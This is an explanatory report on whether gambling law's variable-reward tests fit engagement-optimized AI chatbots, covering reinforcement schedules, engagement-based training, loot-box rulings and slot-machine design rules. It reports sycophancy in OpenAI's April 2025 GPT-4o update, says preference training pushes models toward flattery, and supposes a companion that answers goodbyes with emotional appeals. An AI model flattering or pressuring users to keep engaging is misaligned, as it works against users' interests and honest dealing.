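# Whether gambling law's variable-reward tests should apply to engagement-optimized AI

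## What are variable rewards, and what does it mean to optimize an AI for engagement?

A variable reward follows some of a person's actions but not others, in a pattern the person cannot predict. Slot machines pay out this way. So do loot boxes, which are video game items whose contents depend on chance and stay hidden until the player opens them, often after paying. Gambling regulators have rules for deciding when a chance-based reward amounts to gambling and when a reward design is too harmful to allow, and in 2026 several US states wrote a variable-reward test into laws on chatbots. An engagement-optimized AI is a system whose model or product design a company tunes to raise measures of use, such as session length or return visits. The worry is that if praise, affection or a solved problem reaches the user only occasionally and unpredictably, a chatbot might hold people's attention much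 as a slot machine does.

### Reinforcement schedules

The vocabulary comes from operant conditioning, the study of how an action's consequences change how often a person or animal repeats it. B. F. Skinner, who developed it in the 1930s, put rats and pigeons in a chamber with a lever or disk that released food, and counted their responses. A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which responses earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement, every response earns one, as when a dog gets a treat each time it sits. OpenStax's *6.3 Operant Conditioning*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, describes this as the quickest way to teach a new behaviour.

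The four other basic schedules reward only some responses. On a ratio schedule the reward depends on how many times the person acts. On an interval schedule it also depends on how much time has passed. Either can be fixed or variable:

- Fixed ratio: a reward after a set number of actions. A café stamp card gives a free coffee after every nine purchases.
- Variable ratio: a reward after an unpredictable number of actions. A slot machine pays after two plays, then after thirty.
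- Fixed interval: a reward for the first action after a set time. A hospital pump gives a patient painkiller on request, but only once an hour.
- Variable interval: a reward for the first action after an unpredictable time. Someone who checks a phone for messages finds one only if a friend has written since the last check.

Slot machines pay out on a ratio schedule, so playing twice as often brings twice as many payouts on average, while messages from friends are closer to an interval schedule because checking the phone more often does not make friends write more. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, trained rats to press a lever for food and found that they pressed faster on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule with a matched rate of reward. OpenStax ranks variable ratio as the most productive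 of the four partial schedules and the one on which responding fades most slowly once rewards stop. Persistence is not the same as harm, so it is a separate question how far unpredictability explains the harm of gambling.

*Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* points out that most gambling, strictly speaking, follows a random-ratio schedule, a close relative of variable ratio. Each play has the same chance, q, of paying out, regardless of earlier results. A reward therefore takes 1/q plays on average, and the probability of getting nothing in n plays is (1 − q)^n.

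Suppose each action has a 10% chance of producing a reward. A reward takes 10 actions on average, but the wait varies widely. About half of all rewards arrive within seven actions, while about 12% of runs of 20 actions produce none (0.9 to the power 20). After such a run, the expected wait is still 10 more actions. A café card with ten stamps would give rewards equally often in the long run, but the customer always knows which purchase will earn the coffee.

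Long runs without a reward can also make a subject give up. Pérez and colleagues capped these runs to prevent this. On a schedule that rewarded one press in 20 on average, a rat was certain to get a pellet after 60 unrewarded presses. On a purely random schedule with the same odds, about 5% of these runs would be longer than that.

### How developers train a chatbot

Machine learning also uses the words "reward" and "reinforcement", but with different meanings. A user reward is something a person receives and values, such as a payout, a rare item, points, praise or affection. A training reward is a number, never seen by the user, that the training process adjusts a model to raise.

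Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting it to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of dealing with people until post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

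Many of those ratings come from a second model, the reward model, which learns to imitate human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into a number is to give each response a score r and to set

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater picks A, and if A leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. The developer adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices, and the reward model can then score responses that no rater has seen. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimized for long-term well-being, objects that these judgments are short-sighted. Training on them favours what pleases in the moment, including excessive validation. It therefore pushes models somewhat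 towards flattery even where a company uses no measure of engagement.

Labels can also come from what users do. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained a reward model on such labels. In the simplest scheme in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a response gets the label 1 if the user sent another message after it and 0 if the conversation ended there. A reward model trained on those labels estimates how likely a response is to keep the user talking.

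User rewards and training rewards are easily confused. Suppose a chatbot writes "I missed you today" and the user taps a heart. The message is the user reward. The heart is data, and the score that a reward model learns to give to messages of that kind is a training reward. A developer can compute a training reward for every response, which looks like continuous reinforcement of the model, while only one response in ten gives the user something worth having. The reverse can also happen. Identifying the schedule of user rewards therefore requires examining what the user receives, because the schedule cannot be inferred from the training procedure.

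### Engagement signals and where they act

AI companions are chatbots built to sustain a personal relationship with a user over many sessions, and their makers have an obvious interest in measures of use. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists the typical features of these products as expressions of affection, memory of personal details and a consistent personality. Many people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. The same measures can apply to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, where the user's reward may be a program that finally runs.

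Two companies, Chai and Meta, have described their measures in detail. Chai's appear in work by Irvine and colleagues and in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024). Meta's appear in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

| Engagement signal | What the company counts | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation length | User messages per session | Irvine and colleagues |
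| Continuation | Whether the user carries on within 10 minutes of a response | Nie and colleagues |
| Retry rate | Share of responses the user asks the chatbot to regenerate | Irvine and colleagues |
| Time spent | Average time per visiting user | *Blending Is All You Need* |
| Retention | Share of users active on a given day after their first chat, often day 30 | Irvine and colleagues |
| Breadth | Share of periods in a test week in which a user is active, averaged over users | Nie and colleagues |
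| Depth | Total use during the test week, averaged over users with any use at all | Nie and colleagues |

Thumbs, hearts and star ratings record approval rather than use, though in practice the two can be hard to separate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people leave on Meta AI's messages, partly because hearts were linked to return visits. A share of hearts that was 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of activity in the second week. That is a correlation, but it means a company can aim at retention through a signal that looks like plain satisfaction. One practical reason to do so is that measuring 30-day retention takes 30 days, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from individual responses.

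Engagement signals can act on a product in three places, and the first is model training. "Trained on engagement" can describe several arrangements. In Chai's early system, the company left the language model's weights unchanged. The model drafted several responses each time, and the user saw the one that a reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer. Meta did change its chat model, but mostly by using paid annotators' rankings of how engaging responses were. Nie and colleagues also built predictors of user behaviour and kept two to help select training examples. One predicted whether users would continue the conversation, and the other whether they would give a thumbs-up. They regard the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

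A company can also leave engagement out of training and use it to choose between finished versions. In an A/B test, it gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Meta ran a seven-day test of each new character model, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and treated breadth and depth of engagement as the main measures of success. Seven of the eight models it deployed after launch beat the baseline on both, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Over many rounds, this selection pushes a model towards whatever keeps people using it, even if the training reward includes no engagement signal.

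OpenAI's update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 involved both routes. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward. It then compared candidate versions in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users of the winning version were more likely to come back daily. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later because of its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. That August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A company can stop using time spent and clicks as measures and still select models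 for how often users return.

The third place is the product around the model. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, lists daily login streaks, points and unlockable items such as avatar clothes under the heading of intermittent rewards and gamification. The heading is a little loose, since a badge for every seventh day in a row is a fixed-ratio reward, and the user knows when it will come. A mystery item after a random number of chats would be a variable-ratio reward. Companies can add features like these without changing the model, so a rule about training data would not cover them. A rule about streaks and badges, in turn, would not cover a model selected through A/B tests for keeping users engaged.

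### Classification tests and design tests

The law can apply two kinds of test to a variable reward. A classification test determines whether an activity is gambling, usually by checking for a prize, an outcome that depends on chance, and consideration, the legal term for what the player stakes. A design test determines whether a reward design is allowed, whether or not the activity is gambling.

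A game might let each player spin a prize wheel once a day for free. The wheel involves chance and may offer a prize, but players stake nothing, so it would probably fall outside the usual classification test. A legislature could still ban such wheels in children's games, and that ban would be a design test. A lottery ticket, by contrast, is plainly gambling, but its design may still be lawful.

The two tests lead to quite different arguments about an AI companion. Classification depends on whether affection can be a prize and whether a subscription fee, or perhaps the user's time, counts as a stake. A design test can be applied without settling either question, based on how the rewards arrive and what they are for. By the end of July 2026, JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws, and the variable-reward provisions in some of the new laws are design tests.

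The remaining questions are whether legal tests developed around slot machines and loot boxes fit AI companions and agents that companies tune on engagement signals, and whether developers can choose training rewards that don't produce the reward structures those tests target.

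## When does the law call a random reward gambling?

Most jurisdictions classify an activity as gambling using some version of a test for prize, chance and consideration. In blackjack, the example Velzen (2020) uses in *Loot Boxes*, the bet is the consideration, the shuffled deck supplies the chance, and the payout is the prize. A paid loot box seems to fit the test just as easily, since the player pays, software picks the contents at random, and the player receives an item.

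Regulators and courts have reached opposite conclusions about the same loot boxes, the player packs in the football game FIFA. They disagree about whether a virtual item is a prize, how large a part chance must play, and whether opening a pack is a game in itself or one step in a longer game.

### Consideration

The player's stake, often called consideration, is usually money. Companies that run promotional prize draws often let people enter by post for free, because most definitions of gambling exclude draws without consideration.

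Statutes differ on whether paying is enough or the player must also stand to lose something. Washington State's definition, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out in *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), covers "staking or risking something of value". A company can therefore argue that a customer who always receives an item has risked nothing. The UK's *Gambling Act 2005* rules out that argument for gaming, which it defines as playing a game of chance for a prize. Under section 6, a person can be gaming "whether or not he risks losing anything at the game", so a free spin for a cash prize can be gaming in Britain.

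### Chance

Most games mix luck with skill, and laws differ widely on how much chance a game must involve to count as gambling. The British definition includes games with any element of chance, even one that an exceptionally skilled player could eliminate, but excludes sports. Belgium's gambling statute also accepts chance as a secondary factor. In New York, the outcome must depend on chance "in a material degree". Austria has the narrowest definition of the four, requiring the outcome to depend exclusively or predominantly on chance. A game in which luck accounts for a third of the result would meet the British and Belgian definitions but not the Austrian one.

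Some definitions reach beyond randomness. Washington's also covers a bet on a future event outside the person's control or influence, such as an election.

Whether a game meets any threshold for chance also depends on what the court counts as the game. A court that considers only a FIFA pack will find only chance, because the pack's contents are random, but it will find a good deal of skill if it considers a season of matches in which the pack supplies some of the footballers.

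### Prize

British gaming rules define a prize as "money or money's worth". Keystone Law's *What is gaming?* paraphrases this as money or "anything with value", which is looser than the Gambling Commission's approach. The Commission has focused on whether players can turn an item into cash. A rare weapon that sells for £50 on an open market is probably money's worth, but an outfit locked to one player's account probably isn't, however much the player wants it.

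The same Act defines "prize" more widely for lotteries and prize competitions. Solicitors Journal's *When some prizes are more equal than others* notes that the definition there includes "any money, articles or services". A virtual outfit might qualify as an article or a service more easily than as money's worth, so the answer in Britain can depend on which part of the Act a lawyer starts from.

Washington's definition of a "thing of value" is wider still. It covers money, property and tokens exchangeable for either, as well as any form of credit or promise involving "extension of a service, entertainment or a privilege of playing at a game" without charge. The right to keep playing can therefore be a prize by itself.

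### Big Fish Casino

The outcome of *Kater* depended on that last phrase. Big Fish Casino is an app with electronic slot machines, poker and blackjack. New users received free chips, won more by playing, and could buy more at prices from $1.99 to nearly $250. Its terms of use said the chips had no monetary value and users could not exchange them for cash. Cheryl Kater bought and lost over $1,000 worth of chips. She sued the owner, Churchill Downs, under a Washington law that lets people recover what they lose at illegal gambling games. A district court dismissed her case because it did not consider the chips a thing of value.

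The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2018. Users needed chips to play the casino games and had to buy more if they ran out, but those who won chips could keep playing without paying. The court therefore held that the chips were a thing of value, because they were a form of credit that extended "a privilege of playing". It relied on an earlier Washington case about a vending machine built to resemble a video slot machine. The machine's play points had no cash value of their own, but players could also use them to keep playing.

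Kater also argued that the chips were valuable because players sold them on a black market. The judges rejected this because the terms of use prohibited such sales. The result therefore did not depend on resale, which is the issue in most loot box disputes.

The ruling decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so the judges took the facts from Kater's complaint. They declined to consider Churchill Downs's argument that users received free chips throughout the game and could extend their play at no cost, because the complaint did not say so. They also set aside decisions favourable to free-to-play games under Maryland, Illinois and California law, since those states' statutes differed. Maryland's, for instance, limited recovery to people who lost money at a gaming device, which did not cover virtual gold usable only inside a game.

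In its guidance *Regarding Virtual Casinos*, the Washington State Gambling Commission also stresses access when summarising the case, noting that players could get currency without buying it but could not play without it. A purely decorative item is harder to fit into this reasoning, because its owner could keep playing without it.

### FIFA packs in four European countries

FIFA's Ultimate Team mode lets people assemble a squad of virtual footballers and play matches online. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (2026), described how its packs work in case 4 Ob 82/25z. Players can get packs by completing tasks or by spending either coins earned in the game or points bought with real money. Each pack has a grade and a stated number of rare items, and none is empty, but an algorithm determines which footballers the player receives. Players can trade footballers for coins inside the game. The terms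 of use forbid selling coins or accounts for cash, but a black market exists.

Velzen records that Belgium and the Netherlands declared some loot boxes illegal gambling in 2018. Belgium's definition of gambling requires a game, a stake, a possible loss or gain "of any kind", and an element of chance. In April 2018, Belgium's Gaming Commission reported on four games and found that paid loot boxes in FIFA 18, Overwatch and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive were gambling. The fourth, Star Wars Battlefront II, no longer had paid boxes.

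The Belgian decision depended on whether the items counted as a prize. Players could not sell Overwatch items to one another, but the commission considered the items a gain because players wanted them. Electronic Arts, the publisher of FIFA, stopped selling the game's points in Belgium in January 2019.

In 2018 the Dutch gambling regulator took the position that a loot box broke the law if players could transfer its contents, which gave them a market value. It later ordered Electronic Arts to change the FIFA packs or pay penalties of up to €10 million. A district court upheld the order, but in March 2022 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, overturned it. The judges found that people obtained and used nearly all packs while playing a football game that depends mainly on skill. They concluded that the packs added some chance to that game but were not a separate game of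 chance, so the value of the contents did not affect the outcome.

Austria took a similar route after its courts had disagreed for several years. Lewis Silkin's *Out of the box thinking* describes an early order requiring Sony, which runs the PlayStation store, to refund €338.26 spent on FIFA packs. The court reasoned that resale gave the random items a financial value. DLA Piper's *Unboxing the mystery of loot boxes* reports that an appeal court in Vienna also sided with a player. Then, in September 2024, the Higher Regional Court of Vienna found that the player had no economic aim, because he bought the packs to use their contents in the game and not to profit from them (DLA Piper, 2024).

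The supreme court ruled on that dispute, case 6 Ob 228/24h, on 18 December 2025. The player had spent about €20,000 over four years, according to Esports Legal News (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court shifts the playing field* (2026) explains that the judges upheld the claim's dismissal because chance did not predominate, and that other loot boxes still need case-by-case assessment.

Two more claims over the same game failed within three months. The later one, case 1 Ob 9/26v, concerned €10,057.69. A lower court had rejected it, reasoning that virtual winnings are not an economic benefit if a player cannot turn them into money. The OGH (2026) rejected it in March 2026 on a different ground. It treated Ultimate Team as a whole and found that players can steer the result through skill. Since the outcome did not depend mainly on chance, the judges did not need to consider whether buying a pack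 was an economic risk, whether virtual items could be a benefit, or whether the terms restricting transfer were valid.

Treating the mode as a whole is easier to defend when someone buys a pack to improve a team and then plays with that team than when someone opens packs for their own sake. The claimant in 4 Ob 82/25z argued that people could play the packs as a separate game and might open them only to find valuable footballers to sell. Under the Austrian approach, the same random draw could be gambling on a website that offers nothing else and lawful inside a football game.

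After a public consultation, the British government decided in July 2022 not to extend the *Gambling Act 2005* to loot boxes, so the existing definition of a prize still determines whether they count as gaming. The government preferred protections designed by the games industry and warned that changing the Act could have unintended consequences. British law sets a low threshold for chance and does not require a risk of loss, but FIFA packs stay outside the rules on gaming because players have no authorised way to exchange the contents for cash.

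Section 6 also lets a minister declare by regulation that a specified activity is a game of chance. That power does not extend to the meaning of "prize", so declaring loot boxes a game of chance would not remove the main obstacle.

### Brazil and New York

Brazil has acted through both legislation and the courts. A September 2025 law on protecting children online, which took effect in March 2026, bans paid loot boxes in electronic games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. The ban is a design test that does not depend on any of the three elements of gambling, so prosecutors or regulators do not have to show that a particular box is gambling.

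ANCED, a children's rights organisation, began proceedings in 2021 against several companies over loot boxes sold to minors. It argued that the boxes were disguised gambling aimed at children, citing their coloured lights, limited-time events and random contents. PC Games' *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026) reports that a court agreed in June 2026. The court ordered Activision Blizzard to pay about $3.5 million and Microsoft about $12.6 million in total, and required changes to the games, including age checks and the display of odds. The rulings are civil and carry no criminal penalties for illegal gambling, and the companies can still appeal.

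New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the games company Valve on 25 February 2026. According to Reuters' *New York sues video game developer Valve* (2026), the complaint describes the company's loot boxes as "quintessential gambling". In Counter-Strike 2, players regularly receive sealed cases and can pay $2.49 for a key to open one. Each case holds a random skin, a decorative finish for a weapon. The state has asked the court to stop Valve from selling loot boxes in New York and to award three times Valve's profit from them.

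In May, Valve asked the court to dismiss the case. PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit* reports the company's arguments on two of the elements. On the element of consideration, Valve argues that customers stake or risk nothing, because each pays a flat fee and always gets one skin. On the prize, it argues that skins are not "something of value", because they are not money, property, credits or promises, or tokens that can be exchanged for money or property. That list closely follows New York's statute, which is worded almost identically to Washington's on this point.

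The argument about risk is the weaker of the two. Curatola argues in *Skin in the Game* (2026) that decorative loot boxes meet all three elements, and cites a marketplace with skins priced from under $1 to over $100,000. Someone who pays $2.49 and receives a skin worth ten cents has lost money in the ordinary sense. This reasoning works only if a resale price counts as value, so the dispute over the stake depends on the dispute over the prize.

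Valve has a better case here. It compares skins to baseball cards, which also come in random packs and sometimes resell for enormous sums. If resale value turns a random item into a gambling prize, the state needs a reason why card packs are lawful. The best available reason is Valve's role in the resale market. Players can sell skins on Steam, Valve's online store, and on outside sites. According to the National Law Review, the state alleges that Valve deliberately created a marketplace that gave its items monetary value because that value drives sales of the boxes. In *Kater*, by contrast, the owner prohibited resale. It is less clear that the statute's wording makes the seller's role in the market decisive.

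No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026. The National Law Review observes that private class actions over loot boxes have consistently failed, which makes the state's reliance on gambling law a significant test. A separate federal class action, *Flauto v. Valve*, could produce a decision under Washington law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York and Washington take on the final boss of loot boxes* explains that the judge would first have to find that the players have standing under the recovery law that Kater used.

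### Dual-currency games

Several US states have rewritten the consideration element for online casinos that use two currencies. Suppose a player pays $10 for a bundle of gold coins, which are only for amusement, and receives ten bonus coins as a gift. The player bets the bonus coins on a virtual slot machine and can redeem any winnings for cash. The operator argues that the player paid only for the gold coins and staked nothing of value on the cash game.

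California has banned this dual-currency model since 1 January 2026. Its law, as described in DLA Piper's *States prohibit dual-currency game models* (2026), applies to simulated gambling such as slots, poker and bingo. A bonus coin counts as a stake if the player buys it directly or indirectly and can exchange it for cash or use it for a chance at a prize. Offenders face a fine of $1,000 to $25,000, up to a year in jail, or both. New York has a similar law, while New Jersey's covers a broader range of promotions and contests. Louisiana's legislature also passed a ban, but the governor vetoed it, saying state law already prohibited these games.

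These laws, current as of March 2026, make it harder to avoid the test by calling a stake a gift. They do little about most loot boxes. California's definition requires a game that simulates gambling, and it does not cover a player who buys a random outfit with a single currency.

### Reward schedules and the classification test

Chance is the element closest to a variable reward, but courts applying it consider how far luck determines the outcome, not how often rewards arrive, how long the gaps between them are, or how the pattern affects the player. The contents of a paid box depend entirely on chance whether a rare item appears in half of all openings or in one of every 200. Buying one raffle ticket a year is gambling, while spinning a free wheel for worthless badges every ten seconds usually is not, although only the wheel delivers rewards on a schedule resembling a slot machine's.

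The OGH recorded that the algorithm that fills FIFA packs works the same way whether or not the player used purchased points. A player who earns a pack therefore faces the same schedule of random rewards as one who buys it, but the consideration differs because only the buyer has paid money.

Activities that depend on skill can also produce rewards on an unpredictable schedule. A golfer practising long putts may sink one after three attempts and the next after twenty. This pattern is close to variable-ratio reinforcement, but few courts would call putting a game of chance.

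Companies can sometimes satisfy a chance rule without changing the reward schedule much. PC Gamer reports that to comply with gambling rules in Germany, Valve had to add an item that shows players what is in a Counter-Strike case before they open it. If players have to buy the revealed skin before seeing another, they know what they are getting with each purchase, but rare skins would still turn up after an unpredictable number of purchases.

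Evidence of harm also doesn't easily fit the test. Fachstelle Glücksspielsucht, an Austrian gambling addiction service, criticised the supreme court's ruling in its *Stellungnahme zum OGH-Urteil 6 Ob 228/24h*, citing studies that link loot boxes to excessive spending and addiction-like behaviour. Those studies may be a good reason to change the law, but they could not show that chance predominates in Ultimate Team, which was the question that decided the case.

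| Jurisdiction and decision | Deciding element | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington State, *Kater*, 2018 | Prize: chips extended play | Illegal gambling on the facts alleged |
| Belgium, Gaming Commission report, 2018 | Prize: a gain of any kind counts | Paid loot boxes in three games were gambling |
| Netherlands, Council of State, 2022 | Chance: packs were part of a game of skill | FIFA packs were not gambling |
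| Austria, supreme court, 2025–26 | Chance: skill shaped the outcome of the mode as a whole | FIFA packs were not gambling |
| UK, government decision, 2022 | Prize: items without a route to cash are not money's worth | No extension of the Act |
| Brazil, law on children online, 2025 | None: the ban depends on the game's audience | Paid loot boxes banned in games for minors |
| Brazil, civil rulings, June 2026 | No single element reported: the case concerned random rewards sold to minors | Companies liable, with appeals possible |
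| New York, case against Valve, 2026 | Consideration and prize both in dispute | No reported ruling |
| California, New Jersey and New York, dual-currency laws | Consideration: a "free" second currency no longer avoids the test | Covered games unlawful |

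## Which reward designs do gambling regulators restrict as harmful?

Once an activity counts as gambling, a regulator can license it and control how it works. British and American design rules restrict fast play, displays that mislead players about results or odds, and features that push people to continue. They mostly don't restrict the random payout itself. Britain also banned rewards for gambling for a set time or at a set frequency until January 2026, when its regulator, the Gambling Commission, dropped the ban.

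### Random payouts

The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), its rulebook for online gambling, requires games of chance to be unpredictable. Results must be "acceptably random", and operators must be able to show this with statistical tests. The standards also prohibit adaptive games, which change the odds of winning in response to earlier payouts or takings. For example, if a slot pays out on one spin in 20, the software can't raise the chance to one in five to stop a player from leaving after 40 losses in a row. A bonus round can have different odds, provided a random event triggers it.

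This rule keeps online slots close to a random-ratio schedule, in which every play has the same chance of a reward. The law therefore protects the schedule that critics of variable rewards worry about, because secretly changing a game's odds would be unfair.

Nevada is similarly permissive. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14, Manufacturers, Distributors, etc* (2026) lets chance, skill or both determine the result. Every wager must have a theoretical payout of at least 75%, so a player loses on average no more than 25 cents per dollar staked. A machine also can't change how it works based on the share of wagers it has kept.

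British operators must give players information about their chances before they gamble, but a single figure for the average return is enough. Players can learn little about the reward schedule from that figure. A £1 game that pays £1.90 on half of all spins returns 95% on average, and so does one that pays £950 on one spin in 1,000, though most people who try the second game will never win anything.

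### Speed and autoplay

The Gambling Commission's *RTS 14*, the chapter on product design, requires at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online slot game and the start of the next. For other casino games, apart from poker between players, it requires at least 5 seconds. Players have to release the button and press it again to start each game. Operators can't offer "turbo" or "slam stop" features that bring the result forward, or tools for playing several casino games at once.

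These limits affect how much a player can lose in an hour. At 2.5 seconds a spin, someone playing without a break could make 1,440 spins. With a £1 stake and a 95% return, the expected loss would be £72. A 5-second minimum would halve that to £36 without changing the chance of winning on each spin.

According to Focus Gaming News' *UKGC opens consultation on autoplay and quick spin ban*, the UK Gambling Commission looked at online slots partly because they earned more than any other online gambling product, although only 1.2% of adults in Great Britain played them. The Commission also considered that fast play and frequent chances to bet can increase addiction and the risk of harm.

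Autoplay lets software place a series of bets without a new decision from the player. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 8* bans it in online gaming by requiring customers to commit to each game individually. In *Prohibiting auto-play functionality for online slots*, the Commission cited research that identified autoplay as a potential contributor to gambling harm. When it extended the ban to other games, the Commission argued that removing autoplay adds friction and makes it harder to use several products at once. According to Wiggin's *Remote game design changes*, the first set of design rules for slots dates from 2021, and the new requirements for other casino games date from 17 January 2025.

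The autoplay ban moves players closer to a textbook variable-ratio schedule, because they must press a button for every spin, whereas autoplay users receive payouts without acting each time. The ban would be counterproductive if the Commission aimed to eliminate such schedules, but it makes sense as a way of giving people more chances to stop.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) permits autoplay only if it is off by default and the player physically confirms that they want it. The machine must also leave a reasonable time between games for the player to check the result or stop.

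### Losses disguised as wins

A loss disguised as a win is a result that pays back less than the player staked but comes with the sounds and lights of a win. Suppose a player bets 1.00 on a slot by putting 0.05 on each of 20 lines. One line pays six times its stake, or 0.30, and the other 19 pay nothing. The machine plays winning music, although the player has lost 0.70.

Under the Gambling Commission's RTS 14, British online casinos can no longer celebrate a return that is less than or equal to the total stake, so a player who bets 1.00 and gets 1.00 back shouldn't hear a fanfare. The game can still display the amount, briefly highlight the winning line and play a short sound to mark the result. A separate rule requires it to show the player's net position since the session began.

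Celebrating returns smaller than the stake makes a game seem to reward the player more often. For example, a slot might return more than the stake on 10 spins in 100 and a smaller amount on another 20. The player experiences a "win" about every three spins if the game celebrates all 30, but only every ten spins on average if it celebrates just the real wins. The payouts and the operator's margin are the same in both versions, so a test based only on the odds would not distinguish them.

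Nevada's technical standard has no comparable limit on celebration. It does require machines to show the credits wagered and won, so players can work out that they have lost even if the machine plays celebratory music.

### Near misses

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the pay line with a third just above it. Some near misses are inevitable, because on a physical reel with equally likely stops, a single jackpot symbol lands directly above or below the line twice as often as on it.

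A computer-controlled reel can give some stops more weight than others, so that a top-award symbol lands just above or below the pay line far more often than it would on an evenly weighted reel. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) limited the combined weight of the losing symbols next to a top-award symbol to 12 times that symbol's own weight. Under this generous limit, a jackpot symbol with a weight of 1 out of 64, and a weight of 6 for each neighbour, would appear on the pay line in 1.6% of spins and just above or below it in nearly 19%.

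Nevada had set a stricter limit in 1989 in a dispute over slot machines made by Universal, a Japanese-owned company. The Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reports testimony that a computer in these machines put jackpot symbols on the pay line much more often than random selection would have. The machines didn't pay out any more often than others. The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter them, which affected nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines.

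Ed Allen, an official at the Gaming Control Board, argued that a careful player should be able to estimate the odds by counting symbols over many spins. If each of three independent reels shows the jackpot symbol on the pay line once in 20 spins, the chance of all three showing it together is one in 8,000. Engineered near misses make this estimate too high. A player who sees the symbol on each reel once in ten spins would estimate the chance at one in 1,000, even if it was still one in 8,000.

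Universal's lawyer objected, with some justification, that competitors also used near misses. A lawyer for its rival International Game Technology admitted that the company used "subliminal inducements" above and below the pay line, but said it hadn't "toyed with the pay line". The regulators accepted some misleading displays as normal and acted against those that distorted the official result.

The reel-symbol section of Nevada's February 2026 standard no longer contains the 12:1 limit. The standard instead requires that any reel symbol players can see be able to land as part of a result, unless the game's mode or rules specify otherwise. After a bonus round in which the player picks a box, the game can't reveal a losing result that the player had no chance of picking. It also can't describe a jackpot as "Due" or "Ready to Hit" if that suggests better odds than the real ones. GLI, a company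 that tests gambling equipment, had likewise removed a 9:1 symbol ratio from an early version of its own machine standard, on the ground that it burdened one type of technology more than others.

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's technical standards for online games prohibit software from replacing one losing result with another that looks closer to a win. A game can't show jackpot, jackpot, lemon if the random draw gave cherry, bell, lemon, but this rule allows it to show that result if it was actually drawn. Games that simulate a real device must also match its probabilities, so a virtual coin has to land heads half the time.

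### Pressure to continue

Some of the British rules would make sense even for a product with no random rewards. For example, RTS 14 prohibits gambling products from actively encouraging customers to chase losses (gamble more to try to win back lost money), raise their stakes, or continue after they have indicated that they want to stop.

The Commission defines active encouragement as any specific feature, function or information that "could reasonably be expected" to make the behaviour more likely, so a regulator doesn't need to prove that the designer meant to exploit anyone. Under the guidance, for example, an operator can't automatically buy more chips for a poker player who runs out, display messages urging people to win back their losses, or offer a free game to someone who has chosen to leave. Ordinary rules of play are exempt, such as the option to increase the stake by splitting a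 hand in blackjack.

Operators also can't let customers cancel a withdrawal request. Without this rule, a player who decided to stop would have to keep making the same decision until the money arrived.

The ban on encouraging people to stay is probably the British standard that is easiest to imagine outside gambling. It applies when a user has signalled that they want to leave and a feature is likely to change their mind, and it doesn't require a stake, a prize or a calculation of odds. An AI companion that responded to every goodbye with a new emotional appeal would raise the same concern, even if the appeals were predictable.

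### Rewards for time and frequency

Gambling operators add bonuses and loyalty schemes to their games. These can reward gambling even when the games don't pay out, much as a chatbot app can add login streaks without changing its model. Britain controls them through the Gambling Commission's licence condition *5.1.1*.

Until January 2026, the condition prohibited any benefit that depended on a customer gambling for a predetermined length of time or with a predetermined frequency. An operator could not, for example, give free spins to customers who played for two hours or on five days in a row. The Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025) proposed replacing this with a broader duty. Operators would have had to ensure that their incentives did not lead to "excessive intensity of gambling" that put customers at risk of harm.

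The gambling industry objected that "excessive intensity" was hard to define, and the Commission agreed. It dropped the new duty but still deleted the old ban, noting that respondents had not opposed the deletion and reasoning that other licence rules and advertising regulations already addressed the risk of harm. The changes were due on 19 December 2025 but took effect on 19 January 2026 (Duncalf, 2026, *Reminder*).

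| Feature of a reward scheme | Before 19 January 2026 | Current condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit depends on gambling for a set time or frequency | Prohibited | No specific ban |
| Benefit grows faster than the customer's spending | Prohibited | No specific ban |
| Benefit grows if the customer reaches a target sooner | Prohibited | Prohibited |
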